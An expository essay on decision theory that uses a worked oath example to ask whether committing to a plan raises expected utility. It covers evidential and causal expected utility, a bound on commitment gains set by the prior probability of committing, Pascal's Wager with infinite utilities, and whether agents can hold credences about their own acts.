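# Can committing to a plan raise expected utility by changing the probability of one's own future acts?

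## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. In most textbook problems the agent is uncertain about the outside world, such as the weather or a coin toss, but it can be just as unsure about what it will do later. People often doubt that they will finish what they start, so they make resolutions, promises and oaths, and sometimes make it impossible to back out. Each of these steps seems to improve the agent's prospects by making one of its later acts more likely. Decision theorists disagree about what this improvement consists of and when it occurs.

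Suppose Ana has enrolled in a training course. Her utilities, which are numbers representing how much she values each outcome, are 100 for finishing the course and 0 for dropping it. Before the course starts, she may swear an oath to finish it. Her credence that she will swear, meaning her degree of belief expressed as a probability, is 0.2. She finishes with probability 0.8 if she swears and 0.3 if she does not.

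Weighting the utilities by these probabilities gives 0.8 × 100 = 80 if Ana swears and 0.3 × 100 = 30 if she does not. Her baseline expected utility, before she has settled whether to swear, averages over both possibilities: 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40. Swearing doubles her expected utility to 80, although the course is no easier, its rewards are the same, and she has gained no new ability. The increase comes from her saying a sentence about what she will do. A gain that easy to get looks suspicious, especially because its size depends on how unlikely she thought the oath was beforehand.

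### What "changing the probability" can mean

The claim that Ana changes the probability of her own act could mean that her oath causes her to finish, that it is evidence that she will finish, or merely that she has revised her credence that she will. The numbers in the case are consistent with all three readings.

If the oath is a cause, some later event goes differently because of it. In the sixth week, for example, Ana comes home tired, remembers what she swore in front of her sister, and goes to class when she would otherwise have stayed home. The oath then makes her more likely to finish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who concludes that he should not study because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is to treat passing as fixed when studying makes it more likely. On the causal reading, anyone who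 tells Ana that her oath is pointless because she will either finish or not makes the same mistake.

The oath may instead be only a sign of Ana's determination. Perhaps she swears only when she is already determined, and determined people finish courses whether or not they swear to. Decision theorists and social scientists have to watch for this pattern, called selection, in which the people who commit are those who were already likely to act. The same encyclopedia entry gives an example of evidence without influence. If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads, the result is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, but it doesn't change the coin.

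On the remaining reading, only Ana's opinion changes. Before the choice, her credence that she will finish is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4. Once she knows that she has sworn, it is 0.8. The two conditional figures, 0.8 and 0.3, are the same as before, but she now knows which one applies. Her credence would change in this way whether the oath was a cause or a symptom, so she can't learn from the change which it is. A credence can also rise without any support. A burst of optimism on New Year's Eve might raise Ana's credence from 0.4 to 0.8 without changing how likely she is to drop out in March.

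Revising a forecast also differs from making up one's mind. Ana's sister can forecast that Ana will finish, for example, but only Ana can decide to finish. The philosopher Berislav Marušić (Oxford University Press, 2015) holds that a person can commit herself to an act without being in a position to predict that she will follow through. She settles what she will do in light of reasons for doing it, such as the worth of the course. Evidence about how people like her usually behave bears on the forecast. Whether deciding and forecasting can be separated this cleanly is disputed, but they are different activities on any account.

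### Expected utility and its two forms

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it is worth 5 whether or not it rains, since she stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. The expected utility of taking it is 5 and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so according to the theory, she should take the umbrella.

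Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which act has the highest expected utility, so using 100 and 0 for Ana is only a convention. The gaps between utilities do matter once there are more than two outcomes. If getting wet is worth 2, carrying the umbrella 4, and staying dry without carrying it 8, the outcomes are ranked as before, but leaving the umbrella behind now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

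An important difference between Ana's problem and the walker's is that Ana is uncertain about something she herself will do or fail to do. The walker is uncertain about rain, which decision theorists call a state, meaning something outside the chooser's control that helps determine the outcome. Finishing the course plays the same role in Ana's calculation when she is deciding about the oath.

The definition leaves open what "the probability of an outcome, given the act" means, and decision theorists disagree about it. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment starts from a general scheme that both sides can accept, in which an act's worth is the average value of the outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in it on the supposition that she performs the act. The two sides understand this supposition differently.

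Evidential decision theory reads it as ordinary conditional probability. Writing Cr for credence, u for utility, A for the act and O for an outcome, with the sum running over all the outcomes,

Evidential expected utility of A = Σ Cr(O | A) × u(O)

where Cr(O | A) is the credence that both O and A are true, divided by the credence that A is true. Ana's credence that she will swear and also finish is 0.16. Her credence that she will swear is 0.2. Dividing gives 0.8, and the evidential expected utility of swearing is 80. The calculation takes in everything that swearing would indicate, whatever the source of the connection.

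Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. In its simplest version,

Causal expected utility of A = Σ Cr(A □→ O) × u(O)

where A □→ O abbreviates "if A were done, O would result". The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out this version in 1978. They named the evidential quantity "value", meaning the value of the act as news, and kept the word "utility" for the causal one, which measures how well the act serves the agent's ends. The simple formula assumes that exactly one outcome would result from each act, and Kment points out that this can fail when chance has a hand in the matter. David Lewis's version, also from the standard literature, avoids the difficulty by having the agent spread her credence over "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does now.

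Ana considers three dependency hypotheses: she would finish whether or not she swore, she would drop out whether or not she swore, or she would finish if she swore and drop out if she did not. We assume she gives no credence to a fourth, that she would drop out if she swore and finish if she did not. The table shows the two forms of expected utility under different opinions about the oath, all consistent with 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3.

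| Ana's opinion of the oath | Credence that it makes the difference | Evidential expected utility: swearing / not swearing | Causal expected utility: swearing / not swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accounts for the whole gap | 0.5 | 80 / 30 | 80 / 30 |
| It accounts for part of the gap | 0.2 | 80 / 30 | 56 / 36 |
| It only shows who was determined already | 0 | 80 / 30 | 40 / 40 |

In the top row, her credences are 0.3 that she would finish either way, 0.5 that the oath makes the difference and 0.2 that she would drop out either way. Learning that she has sworn would not change them, so the oath is worth 50 on both calculations. In the bottom row, she is certain that the oath changes nothing. The probability that she was a finisher all along is 0.8 if she swears and 0.3 if she does not, which averages to 0.4, and the causal sum uses 0.4 for either choice. The middle row combines the two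 cases. Her credence that she would finish either way is 0.6 if she swears and 0.3 if she does not, which averages to 0.36, and her credence that the oath makes the difference is 0.2 whether or not she swears. Swearing then has a causal worth of 20, although the gap between swearers and non-swearers is still 50.

If swearing the oath could not deter her, the causal gain from it is 100 times her credence that the oath makes the difference. The evidential gain is 50 in every row. The two gains are equal when the act is probabilistically independent of the facts it cannot influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this condition in general form, and only the top row meets it. The best-known case in which it fails is Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has already fixed the agent's reward.

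### From intentions to binding

A commitment, in the broad sense, is any step, inward or outward, by which an agent settles now what it will do later. An oath is one kind, and philosophers have written about several others. The names of these kinds overlap in ordinary speech, but the kinds differ in how they affect the probability of the agent's later acts, since some remove options and others don't.

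An intention is the simplest of them. Someone who intends to write a book review, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), may not have opened the book yet, but she has settled on writing the review. This separates an intention from a desire, since a person can want to write the review more than anything else and still not have decided to. The philosopher Michael Bratman therefore treats intentions as attitudes that control conduct and that people tend to keep without reconsidering them. Many philosophers add that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, which would explain why "I intend to go, but I might not" sounds odd. If they are right, Ana cannot intend to finish without believing that she will. Others deny the link. Donald Davidson's counterexample is a man who intentionally makes ten carbon copies as he writes, without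 knowing whether all ten are coming through.

A plan is larger than an intention. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans of action, and a Metapsychology review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* recalls his description of plans as "intentions writ large". Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, gives the example of an academic who plans to attend a conference. The plan is partial because he has not yet decided which sessions to attend or what to have for breakfast. It is hierarchical because the choice between train and plane makes sense only within the plan to go. It also rules out a faculty meeting on the same day. He could still go to the meeting, but he no longer treats it as an option and will not reconsider unless he learns something new. Ana's plan to finish might likewise leave open which evenings she studies.

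Unlike an intention or a plan, a promise cannot stay private, because it creates an obligation to someone else. If a colleague promises a friend a lift home, only the friend acquires a right to the lift. According to Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, the promisor communicates an intention to undertake an obligation by that very communication. In Holly Smith's example, a dean recruiting a professor promises to give the chemistry department three new posts, which he had no duty to provide before the promise. A promise thus changes the moral standing of a future act, which may well lead to a change in the act's probability but is distinct from it.

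An oath is a solemn declared commitment, usually public, and the person who swears it often appeals to something sacred or names a penalty for failure. A witness who swears in court to tell the truth can still lie, but the oath makes lying a graver matter for her. A vow is similar. Thomas Aquinas, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), held that a vow is a promise made to God and that it requires deliberation, a purpose of the will and the promise itself. He considered speaking the words aloud and having others witness them to be confirmations that people sometimes add. Ana has declared her oath, and she remains physically able to drop the course. Her keeping probability, the probability that she performs the promised act once she has committed, is 0.8.

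A precommitment is a step the agent takes in advance to remove some of its later options or attach penalties to them. In Verbeek's retelling of Ulysses and the Sirens, an office worker wants to get home to dinner, but his friends will call him into his favourite bar if he walks past it. He could decide to wave and keep walking, which would be an intention, or he could take another route home, which would be a precommitment. The social theorist Jon Elster reserves "commitment" for steps like the second, which leave the agent with only some of the options he would otherwise have had. This report also counts steps that add penalties, so Ana would precommit by giving a friend 500 euros to keep if she dropped out.

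Binding is the limiting case, in which an agent commits irrevocably to a future course of action, leaving no later choice, so the keeping probability is 1. A traveller who boards a non-stop train, for example, can't choose to get off before the terminus once the doors close. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two ways of understanding the ability to bind oneself. On the first, the agent has extra acts available, each of which leads straight to the outcome that following a certain plan would have led to. On the second, the agent has no extra acts but has enough willpower to carry out whatever it plans. If Ana had the extra acts, she could sign something today that guaranteed she would finish the course, and she would never face a choice on the evening in the sixth week when she is tired. With the willpower instead, she would face that evening like anyone else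 and would go to class.

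## How the prior probability of committing limits the gain

When Ana swears, her expected utility rises from 40 to 80. The size of the rise depends partly on how likely she thought the oath was beforehand, and a little algebra shows how. Let C stand for committing, p for the prior probability of committing, and V for evidential expected utility. Ana will either commit or not, so

Baseline = p × V(C) + (1 − p) × V(not C)

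Subtracting the baseline from V(C) and collecting terms gives

V(C) − baseline = (1 − p) × (V(C) − V(not C))

An agent who commits gains only the fraction 1 − p of the difference between V(C) and V(not C), where p is her prior probability of committing. Her expected utility before committing already included the rest, because she thought she might commit. For Ana, V(C) is 80, V(not C) is 30 and p is 0.2, so the gain is 0.8 × 50 = 40.

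If Ana does not swear, her expected utility falls from 40 to 30. The possible rise of 40 and the possible fall of 10 balance when weighted by their probabilities, since 0.2 × 40 = 8 and 0.8 × 10 = 8. They balance whatever the numbers are, so Ana can't expect settling the question to leave her above her baseline on average.

### Jeffrey's averaging rule

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this kind of averaging an axiom of his theory in *The Logic of Decision*. He assigned a desirability, or "news value", to every proposition, including propositions about what the agent does. As Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, sets out the rule, if A and B cannot both be true, then

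Des(A or B) = Des(A) × P(A | A or B) + Des(B) × P(B | A or B)

Substituting C and "not C" for A and B gives the baseline formula. "C or not C" is certain, so the two conditional probabilities are p and 1 − p. The left-hand side is the desirability of something the agent already knows, which is her expected utility before any news arrives. Jeffrey set this to zero by convention, so on his scale the desirability of each act is the gain or loss that comes with it. Ana's swearing has a desirability of 40 and her not swearing has −10.

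The agent can also divide up the possibilities differently without changing the result, as the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* points out. Ana can ignore the oath and sort the possibilities by whether she finishes, and she still gets 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40. According to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, even causal decision theorists tend to accept that the desirability of a proposition is an average of this kind. They disagree with Jeffrey about whether an agent should choose acts by their desirability.

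Schwarz also notes that someone who prefers A to B will value "A or B" more highly after learning that A is more likely than B. Ana's baseline likewise rises if she becomes more confident that she will swear, even though the oath is no more effective. The table keeps her figures of 80 and 30 and varies only p.

| Prior probability of swearing | Baseline | Gain if she swears | Loss if she does not |
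|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.5 | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 79.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 |

### How many times larger expected utility can become

Suppose no outcome has a negative utility. Then (1 − p) × V(not C) cannot be negative either, so p × V(C) is at most the baseline, and

V(C) ≤ baseline / p

Committing can therefore multiply expected utility by at most 1/p, where p is the prior probability of committing. For Ana, p is 0.2, so the largest possible factor is five, but committing only doubles her expected utility, from 40 to 80. The limit does not restrict her gain, because it would allow an expected utility of 40/0.2 = 200, and no possible outcome is worth more than 100 to her.

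Without the assumption about negative utilities, the limit can fail. If dropping out were worth −100 to Ana, swearing would be worth 60, not swearing −40, and her baseline would be −20. Dividing −20 by 0.2 gives −100, which is less than the 60 it is supposed to limit. For the limit to hold on every scale, utility has to be measured from the worst possible outcome. Swearing is then 160 above the worst outcome and the baseline is 80 above it, a factor of two, which is well within the limit of five.

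Probabilities have a fixed zero, so the corresponding limit on them needs no such care. Let F stand for performing the promised act. An agent cannot be more confident that she will both commit and perform the act than that she will perform it, so p × Cr(F | C) ≤ Cr(F), and

Cr(F | C) ≤ Cr(F) / p

Ben gives himself a 0.1 chance of quitting smoking this year and a 0.2 chance of swearing an oath to quit. His probability of keeping the oath if he swears it can be at most 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only if he is sure he won't quit without the oath. If he also claims a 0.9 chance of keeping the oath, he contradicts himself, because swearing and then quitting would alone have a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is more than the 0.1 he gives to quitting at all.

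Ben can repair this by raising his credence that he will quit to at least 0.18, lowering his credence that he will swear to about 0.11, or admitting that his oaths are less reliable than he claimed. The inequality doesn't determine which he should do. If he has kept every serious oath he ever swore, he probably ought to be more optimistic about quitting. The limit is a check on whether his opinions are consistent with each other, not a cap on his willpower.

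The same reasoning applied to failure gives a lower bound on the keeping probability, because the probability of failing after committing can be at most the overall probability of failing divided by p. If an agent is 0.9 confident of committing and 0.5 confident of performing the act, her keeping probability must therefore be between about 0.44 and 0.56. The range is narrow because someone almost certain to commit has in effect already assumed that she will when forecasting her act.

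### Why a small gain can still be a good reason

None of this bears directly on whether Ana should swear. She can swear, which is worth 80, or not swear, which is worth 30. The baseline isn't a third option. In every row of the table the gain and the loss add up to 50, which is the difference that matters for her choice and doesn't depend on p.

Suppose Ana is 99% sure that she will swear the oath, and the embarrassment of swearing in front of her sister would lower her utility by 5 points. She would have 75 if she swore, even after the embarrassment, and 30 if she didn't. It would therefore be a mistake to decide against swearing because the oath adds only half a point to her prospects, since her prospects are good only because she expects to swear. Similarly, a driver who is certain she will brake at a red light gains almost nothing, relative to her expectations, by braking.

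Some philosophers deny that an agent has any credence about an act while she is deliberating about it. If they are right, p and the baseline are undefined during deliberation, but she can still compare 80 with 30, provided the two conditional figures make sense without p.

Confusing the baseline with the value of not committing also leads to double counting. Suppose Ana knows her baseline is 40, hears that people who swear do 50 points better than people who don't, and concludes that swearing would bring her to 90. The correct figure is 80, because her baseline already included 0.2 × 50 = 10 points for the chance that she would swear, and she has counted them twice. With p at 0.9, the same mistake gives 75 + 50 = 125, which is more than finishing the course for certain would be worth.

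The error is easy to make because the baseline is usually the figure people know. When someone asks Ana how likely she is to finish, she answers 0.4, which already allows for the resolutions she might make. Before adding the 50, she has to find her prospects without the oath by subtracting the oath's contribution and dividing by the probability that she doesn't take it: (40 − 0.2 × 80) / 0.8 = 30.

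### One set of numbers, two stories

The oath may not cause the 50-point difference in finishing rates. Suppose first that it does, so that anyone on the course would finish with probability 0.8 if she swore and 0.3 if she didn't, and that the one person in five who swears is otherwise no different from the rest.

Suppose instead that oaths have no effect on whether people finish. One person in five is keen, and keen people finish with probability 0.8 whether or not they swear. Everyone else finishes with probability 0.3. All the keen people swear and nobody else does. Ana can't tell whether she is keen, so her credence that she is keen is 0.2.

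Ana would have the same credences about swearing and finishing in both stories. As before, swearing raises her causal expected utility by 50 points if the oath works. If the oath only attracts students who are already keen, her causal expected utility is 40 whether or not she swears. An instructor who made the whole class take the oath would double the completion rate from 40% to 80% in the first story and leave it at 40% in the second.

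If oaths only attract keen people, Ana's optimism after swearing is still justified, because she has learned that she is keen. Lewis objected to evidential decision theory because it recommends "managing the news" about matters outside the agent's control. Swearing to get good news about her own keenness would be an example.

The two theories differ on what Ana should do if swearing the oath lowers her utility. If it took away 30 points, swearing would have an evidential expected utility of 50, against 30 for not swearing, but a causal expected utility of 10, against 40. An evidential theorist can reply that people usually have some sense of their own keenness before they swear. If Ana already knew she was keen, the oath would be no further evidence, and on both theories she should not swear. The strength of this reply depends on how well people know themselves.

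Under the causal theory, the gain from committing can also depend on p. Suppose oaths work only on the sort of person who swears them, so Ana's credence that the oath would make the difference is 0.5 if she swears and 0 if she does not. Before she decides, that credence averages 0.5 × p. The causal gain from swearing is then 10 points when p is 0.2 and 45 points when p is 0.9. It rises with p because the more confident Ana is that she will swear, the more confident she is that swearing would help.

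### Bounds on what the oath would cause

The 1/p limit applies to the probability that Ana finishes given that she swears. It doesn't necessarily apply to the probability that she would finish if she swore, which causal decision theory uses. The two probabilities differ when people who swear are unlike those who don't in ways that affect whether they finish.

Suppose strongly addicted smokers swear oaths and quit half the time. Weakly addicted smokers see no need for an oath, keep putting off quitting and never quit, although all of them would quit if they swore. Ben doesn't know which kind he is, and his credence that he is strongly addicted is 0.2. His credence that he will swear is then 0.2, his credence that he will quit is 0.1, and his keeping probability is 0.5, which equals the limit. But the probability that he would quit if he swore is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. This causal probability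 exceeds the limit because it includes what weakly addicted smokers would do after an oath they never swear. Without selection, those who don't swear would respond as the swearers do, so the two probabilities would be equal and the limit would hold for both.

In *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems* (1999), the economist Charles Manski studied how far apart they can be for planners such as doctors, who have to choose treatments using records of patients whose treatments somebody else chose. He split the average result of giving everyone a treatment into a part for those who received it and a part for those who did not. The records contain only the first part, so the second could lie anywhere between the worst and best possible results.

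For Ana, swearers contribute 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the probability that she would finish if she swore. The non-swearers, with a weight of 0.8, might all drop out after an oath or might all finish, so that probability is between 0.16 and 0.96. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the same interval from joint probabilities. The causal probability is at least the probability of swearing and finishing, and at most one minus the probability of swearing and dropping out, which for Ana is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. They also show that the interval cannot be narrower without further assumptions, because each value inside it holds in some causal model with the same joint probabilities.

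*Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) writes the upper bound as the joint probability plus one minus the probability of the treatment, so the width of the interval is 1 − p. When fewer people swear the oath, we can learn less from their record about what it would do for everyone else. If p were 0.9, the interval would be only 0.1 wide.

The same method puts the probability that Ana would finish if she did not swear between 0.24 and 0.44. Swearing might therefore lower her chance of finishing by as much as 28 percentage points or raise it by as much as 72. Manski proves that such an interval for the difference between two options always contains zero, so the gap in finishing rates between swearers and non-swearers, however large, can never establish by itself that the oath helps.

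The range narrows if we assume that the oath never makes anyone drop out who would otherwise have finished. Tian and Pearl's formulas then put the probability that Ana would finish if she swore between 0.40 and 0.96, and the probability that she would finish without swearing between 0.24 and 0.40. The causal gain is now between 0 and 72 percentage points. It is 0 in the story in which oaths only attract the keen, and 50 in the story in which they work. The assumption is strong, because even one person who quit the course out of resentment at being pushed into an oath would violate it.

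These bounds give the range of expected utilities consistent with the frequencies. If Ana has a credence for each dependency hypothesis, she has an exact causal expected utility, which must lie within the bounds. An agent without such credences needs another rule. Manski discusses the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, without claiming that it is optimal. Under this rule Ana should not swear, because her worst case is 24 if she doesn't swear and 16 if she does. If we also assume that oaths never hurt, the worst case for swearing rises to 40, and she should swear under this rule. The first result is hard to take seriously as advice about oaths, since the worst case for swearing, p × 80, is low mainly because few people swear.

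A trial that assigned the oath at random would remove the selection and measure the average effect directly. But an agent's own history can put her in a group for which the average is wrong. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with invented data about a painkiller. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 given nothing. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users. Mr. B, who chose not to take the drug and survived, is thinking of starting it. He belongs to a group that neither study examined separately, so neither study's death rate for users (1.6% and 0.2%) gives his risk. The combined data put it between 0.2% and 3.1%.

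Something similar would apply to Ana if she had dropped out of an earlier course without swearing an oath. Suppose a trial found that 60% of people finish when the organisers make them swear, and the other figures stay the same. Tian and Pearl's formula then implies that between 36% and 79% of those who dropped out without an oath would have finished with one. That range applies to Ana if her susceptibility to oaths has not changed since. Tian and Pearl consider such constancy reasonable for bodies and less so for economies, but a person's resolve could easily change between courses.

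### When the stakes are infinite

The arithmetic so far assumes finite utilities, but the best-known argument for making a commitment, Pascal's Wager, relies on an infinite one. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that anyone who gives God's existence some positive probability should wager for God. Wagering for God means adopting a way of life that fosters belief and keeping to it until death, so it is a commitment in the broad sense. If God exists, the reward is infinite. Infinity multiplied by any positive credence is still infinite, so wagering for God has infinite expected utility, while wagering against God has only a finite expected utility.

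Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, argues that Pascal's conclusion does not follow even if every premise is true. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as wagering outright. The same is true of wagering only if a die lands six, or only if one's lottery ticket wins. Decision theorists call such plans mixed strategies. Jeffrey and the philosopher Antony Duff had made the central point before, and Hájek extends it to everything a person might do. Someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer should still give some positive probability to eventually wagering for God, so going for the beer also has infinite expected utility.

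In the terms used for Ana, the baseline is infinite whenever p is above zero. The gain from committing is then infinity minus infinity, which has no definite value. The choice never depended on the baseline, so an infinite baseline alone would not affect it. If refusing now meant refusing for good, refusal would have only finite value and wagering would still win. Hájek and Jackson grant Pascal this much in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. But a chance of wagering later after refusing now makes V(not C) infinite as well, so wagering now no longer has the higher expected utility. Hájek adds that moving to causal decision theory would not help, since the causal probabilities would be positive too.

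Monton (2011) replies in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* by considering what happens after the die has landed. A ticket with a 10% chance of winning $500 is worth $50 before the draw and nothing after it has lost. Similarly, an agent whose die comes up wrong is back where she started, and whatever made it rational to roll once makes it rational to roll again. If she keeps rolling, she is certain to end up believing, so she might as well start believing now. Hájek had answered in advance that her expectation remains infinite after a bad roll, whatever she does next. Both points can be true, because the failed roll can no longer lead her to believe but later chances remain.

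Monton concedes that his reply doesn't work for people who cannot believe at will and can only try. Such a person may come to believe without trying, so not trying also has infinite expected utility. He also mentions an agent who decides to put off believing for 50 years, whose plan has infinite expected utility if she has any chance of living that long. These concessions largely support Hájek on the question of whether committing now adds anything.

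George Schlesinger proposed a tie-breaker: when several options have infinite expected utility, choose the one most likely to win the prize. Hájek finds this plausible but points out that it is an extra premise, which Pascal never stated. Hájek and Jackson observe that anyone who adopts it has to ask which option maximises the probability of wagering, whether that is trying to wager, intending to, or something else.

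A more thorough remedy changes the arithmetic of infinity. Jackson and Rogers argued in 2019 that a 0.9 chance of an infinite good is clearly better than a 0.1 chance of it, so a theory that ranks them equally must be using the wrong numbers. Hájek shows that the surreal numbers, invented by the mathematician John Conway, avoid this problem. They include an infinite number ω, and half of ω is smaller than ω. Let g be the credence that God exists and q the probability of wagering later after refusing now. Ignoring finite amounts, wagering is worth g × ω and refusing is worth q × g × ω. The averaging identity works again, and the gain from committing is (1 − p) × (1 − q) × g × ω, which is infinite but definite. A sceptic can still avoid this conclusion if her credence in God is infinitely small, such as 1/ω, since 1/ω times ω is only 1.

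Hájek thinks Pascal could not accept this repair. Pascal held that salvation is the best thing possible, but in Conway's system ω + 1 is greater than ω, so a reward of ω could be improved on. If neither adding to infinity nor multiplying it by a positive number changes its value, wagering is only one of countless equally good options, whereas if both do, salvation could have been better. Hájek and Jackson report that several philosophers would rather give up or reinterpret Pascal's theology, for example by saying that salvation is the best thing possible for human beings as they are.

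Others replace the infinite reward with a finite one large enough to persuade even the most sceptical person who gives God's existence some positive probability. With a finite reward, committing can again multiply expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, by at most 1/p.

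## Whether an agent can assign probabilities to its own acts

The gain from committing depends on p, Ana's credence that she will swear, but several philosophers hold that she cannot rationally have such a credence while she is making up her mind. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this in 1977, and thought that almost anyone would find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things one can do or not do as one pleases. The philosopher Isaac Levi expressed the thesis in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction", and the economist Itzhak Gilboa and the philosopher Huw Price defend versions of it. On their view, Ana's sister may give the oath a probability of 0.2, and so may Ana a week before she thinks about it, but Ana should not assign it a probability once she starts deliberating.

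Philosophers call a credence about an option still under deliberation an act credence. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes a weak thesis, that the agent can't be certain which option she will choose, from a strong one, that she has no act credences. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) accepts the strong thesis but amends the weak one. He allows the agent to be certain that she will take one or another of her options, as long as nothing she fully believes rules any of them out. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects the strong thesis, and most of the later debate has been about his replies.

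### Acts that come later

Defenders of the thesis generally apply it only to the options an agent is deliberating over now. Levi allows someone at the first stage of a longer problem to have credences about what she will choose at the second, given each of her present options. He thinks she can regard her later choices as she regards other people's. Frank Ramsey made the same exception in the 1920s. According to Liu and Price's *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), he thought a person could ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?" by dissociating herself from her future self.

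Liu and Price's *Heart of DARCness* (2019) illustrates the difference between deciding and predicting with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks him whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. If he says yes to the first question, he has ordered toast and will have to pay for it, whereas a yes to the second only tells her what he expects.

Finishing the course is months away, so Ana may predict it while she decides whether to swear. She can give it a probability of 0.8 if she swears and 0.3 if she doesn't. Only her credence in the swearing itself is in dispute. But her overall credence of 0.4 that she will finish depends on that disputed figure. Rabinowicz points out that if an event's probability depends on a present option, anyone who has a credence in the event can work backwards to a credence in the option:

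Cr(swear) = (Cr(finish) − Cr(finish | not swear)) / (Cr(finish | swear) − Cr(finish | not swear))

For Ana this is (0.4 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.2. If the strong thesis is true, she has to give up both the 0.4 and the 0.2. While she deliberates, she can say only that her credence in finishing is between 0.3 and 0.8 and her baseline expected utility is between 30 and 80.

The usual definition of a conditional credence divides by the credence in the condition, so if Ana has no credence that she will swear, her conditional figures might seem undefined too. Rabinowicz replies that an agent's credences can have gaps, provided she could fill them in consistently. Hájek, for independent reasons, has long argued against defining conditional probability as a ratio. On either view Ana can still compare 80 with 30, but she has to be careful about what else she believes. Her original numbers imply a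 credence of 0.4 that she has sworn if she finishes, and of about 0.07 that she has sworn if she drops out. Anyone who has both of these credences as well as the 0.8 and the 0.3 can solve for p, which fills the gap.

### Agency

Much of the thesis's appeal comes from the feeling that people who forecast their own choices treat themselves as bystanders. The philosopher Jennie Louise (2009) set this out as an argument, though she did not endorse it. In this argument, someone who deliberates presupposes that she is an agent who can act for reasons, while someone who predicts her own act presupposes that she is an object pushed around by causes outside her control. Anyone who does both at once therefore contradicts herself.

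Hájek denies that prediction presupposes any such thing. A waiter may expect a regular customer to order red wine because he knows what she likes and can put himself in her place, without regarding her as a machine. If his forecast is compatible with her agency, her own forecast should be too. Some people reply that she can't take both perspectives at once, just as nobody can see the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck and a rabbit simultaneously. Hájek answers that a credence is not an experience, and that people have many credences they aren't attending to.

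In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks choosing wine is too easy a case. She borrows a harder one from Marušić, in which someone who has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions is considering a marathon. Another runner always keeps her resolutions but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in the entry lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be mistaken to think of giving up as something that might happen to her, like losing the lottery, because whether she gives up is up to her.

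Vavova claims that deliberation complicates prediction, because the same 30% bears differently on what to do when the outcome is up to the agent. She doesn't conclude that the runner should have no credence. A smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit will plan badly, for example by trying to quit during a stressful month with nobody to help. Vavova's claim is much weaker than Levi's thesis, and Ana could accept it and keep her 0.2.

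*Prediction and Decision* (2026) also gives an example of predicting an act without deciding on it. Suppose neuroscientists who can control your thoughts through a chip in your brain tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You predict that you will go walking, but you haven't decided to. Levi needs the further claim that people can't keep predicting an act once they start deciding whether to do it.

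### Evidence about one's own choice

Price argues that an agent has no evidence, from her own point of view, about how she will choose. Ana's sister can use Ana's history to predict what she will do, but for Ana the choice is still open and hers to make. If credences should reflect evidence and Ana has none about her choice, she should have no credence about it.

Hájek replies that the agent has plenty of evidence about what she will choose. She knows what she chose in similar situations and what people like her usually choose. She may also notice a slight inclination one way, which nobody else can detect. Price says that an agent's authority over her own acts "trumps" anyone's prediction. Hájek answers that, if so, the onlookers rather than the agent should give up their credences, since they lack the information she has. Even an agent with no evidence might reasonably have a credence. For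 example, someone in a maze with no reason to prefer left or right could give each a probability of one half.

The philosopher James Joyce, who defends causal decision theory, draws a different conclusion from the agent's authority. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he argues that an agent's beliefs about her immediate acts are closely tied to the causes of those acts. By making up her mind, she creates evidence that outweighs any earlier correlations, so she may legitimately ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. Joyce calls this the Evidential Autonomy Thesis. If Ana decides to swear, it no longer matters that only one student in five does. Being entitled to ignore evidence doesn't mean she has none, though, and Joyce accepts that agents can assign probabilities to their own acts. The principle also wouldn't let Ana ignore evidence about whether she will finish,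 because she can't settle that by deciding tonight.

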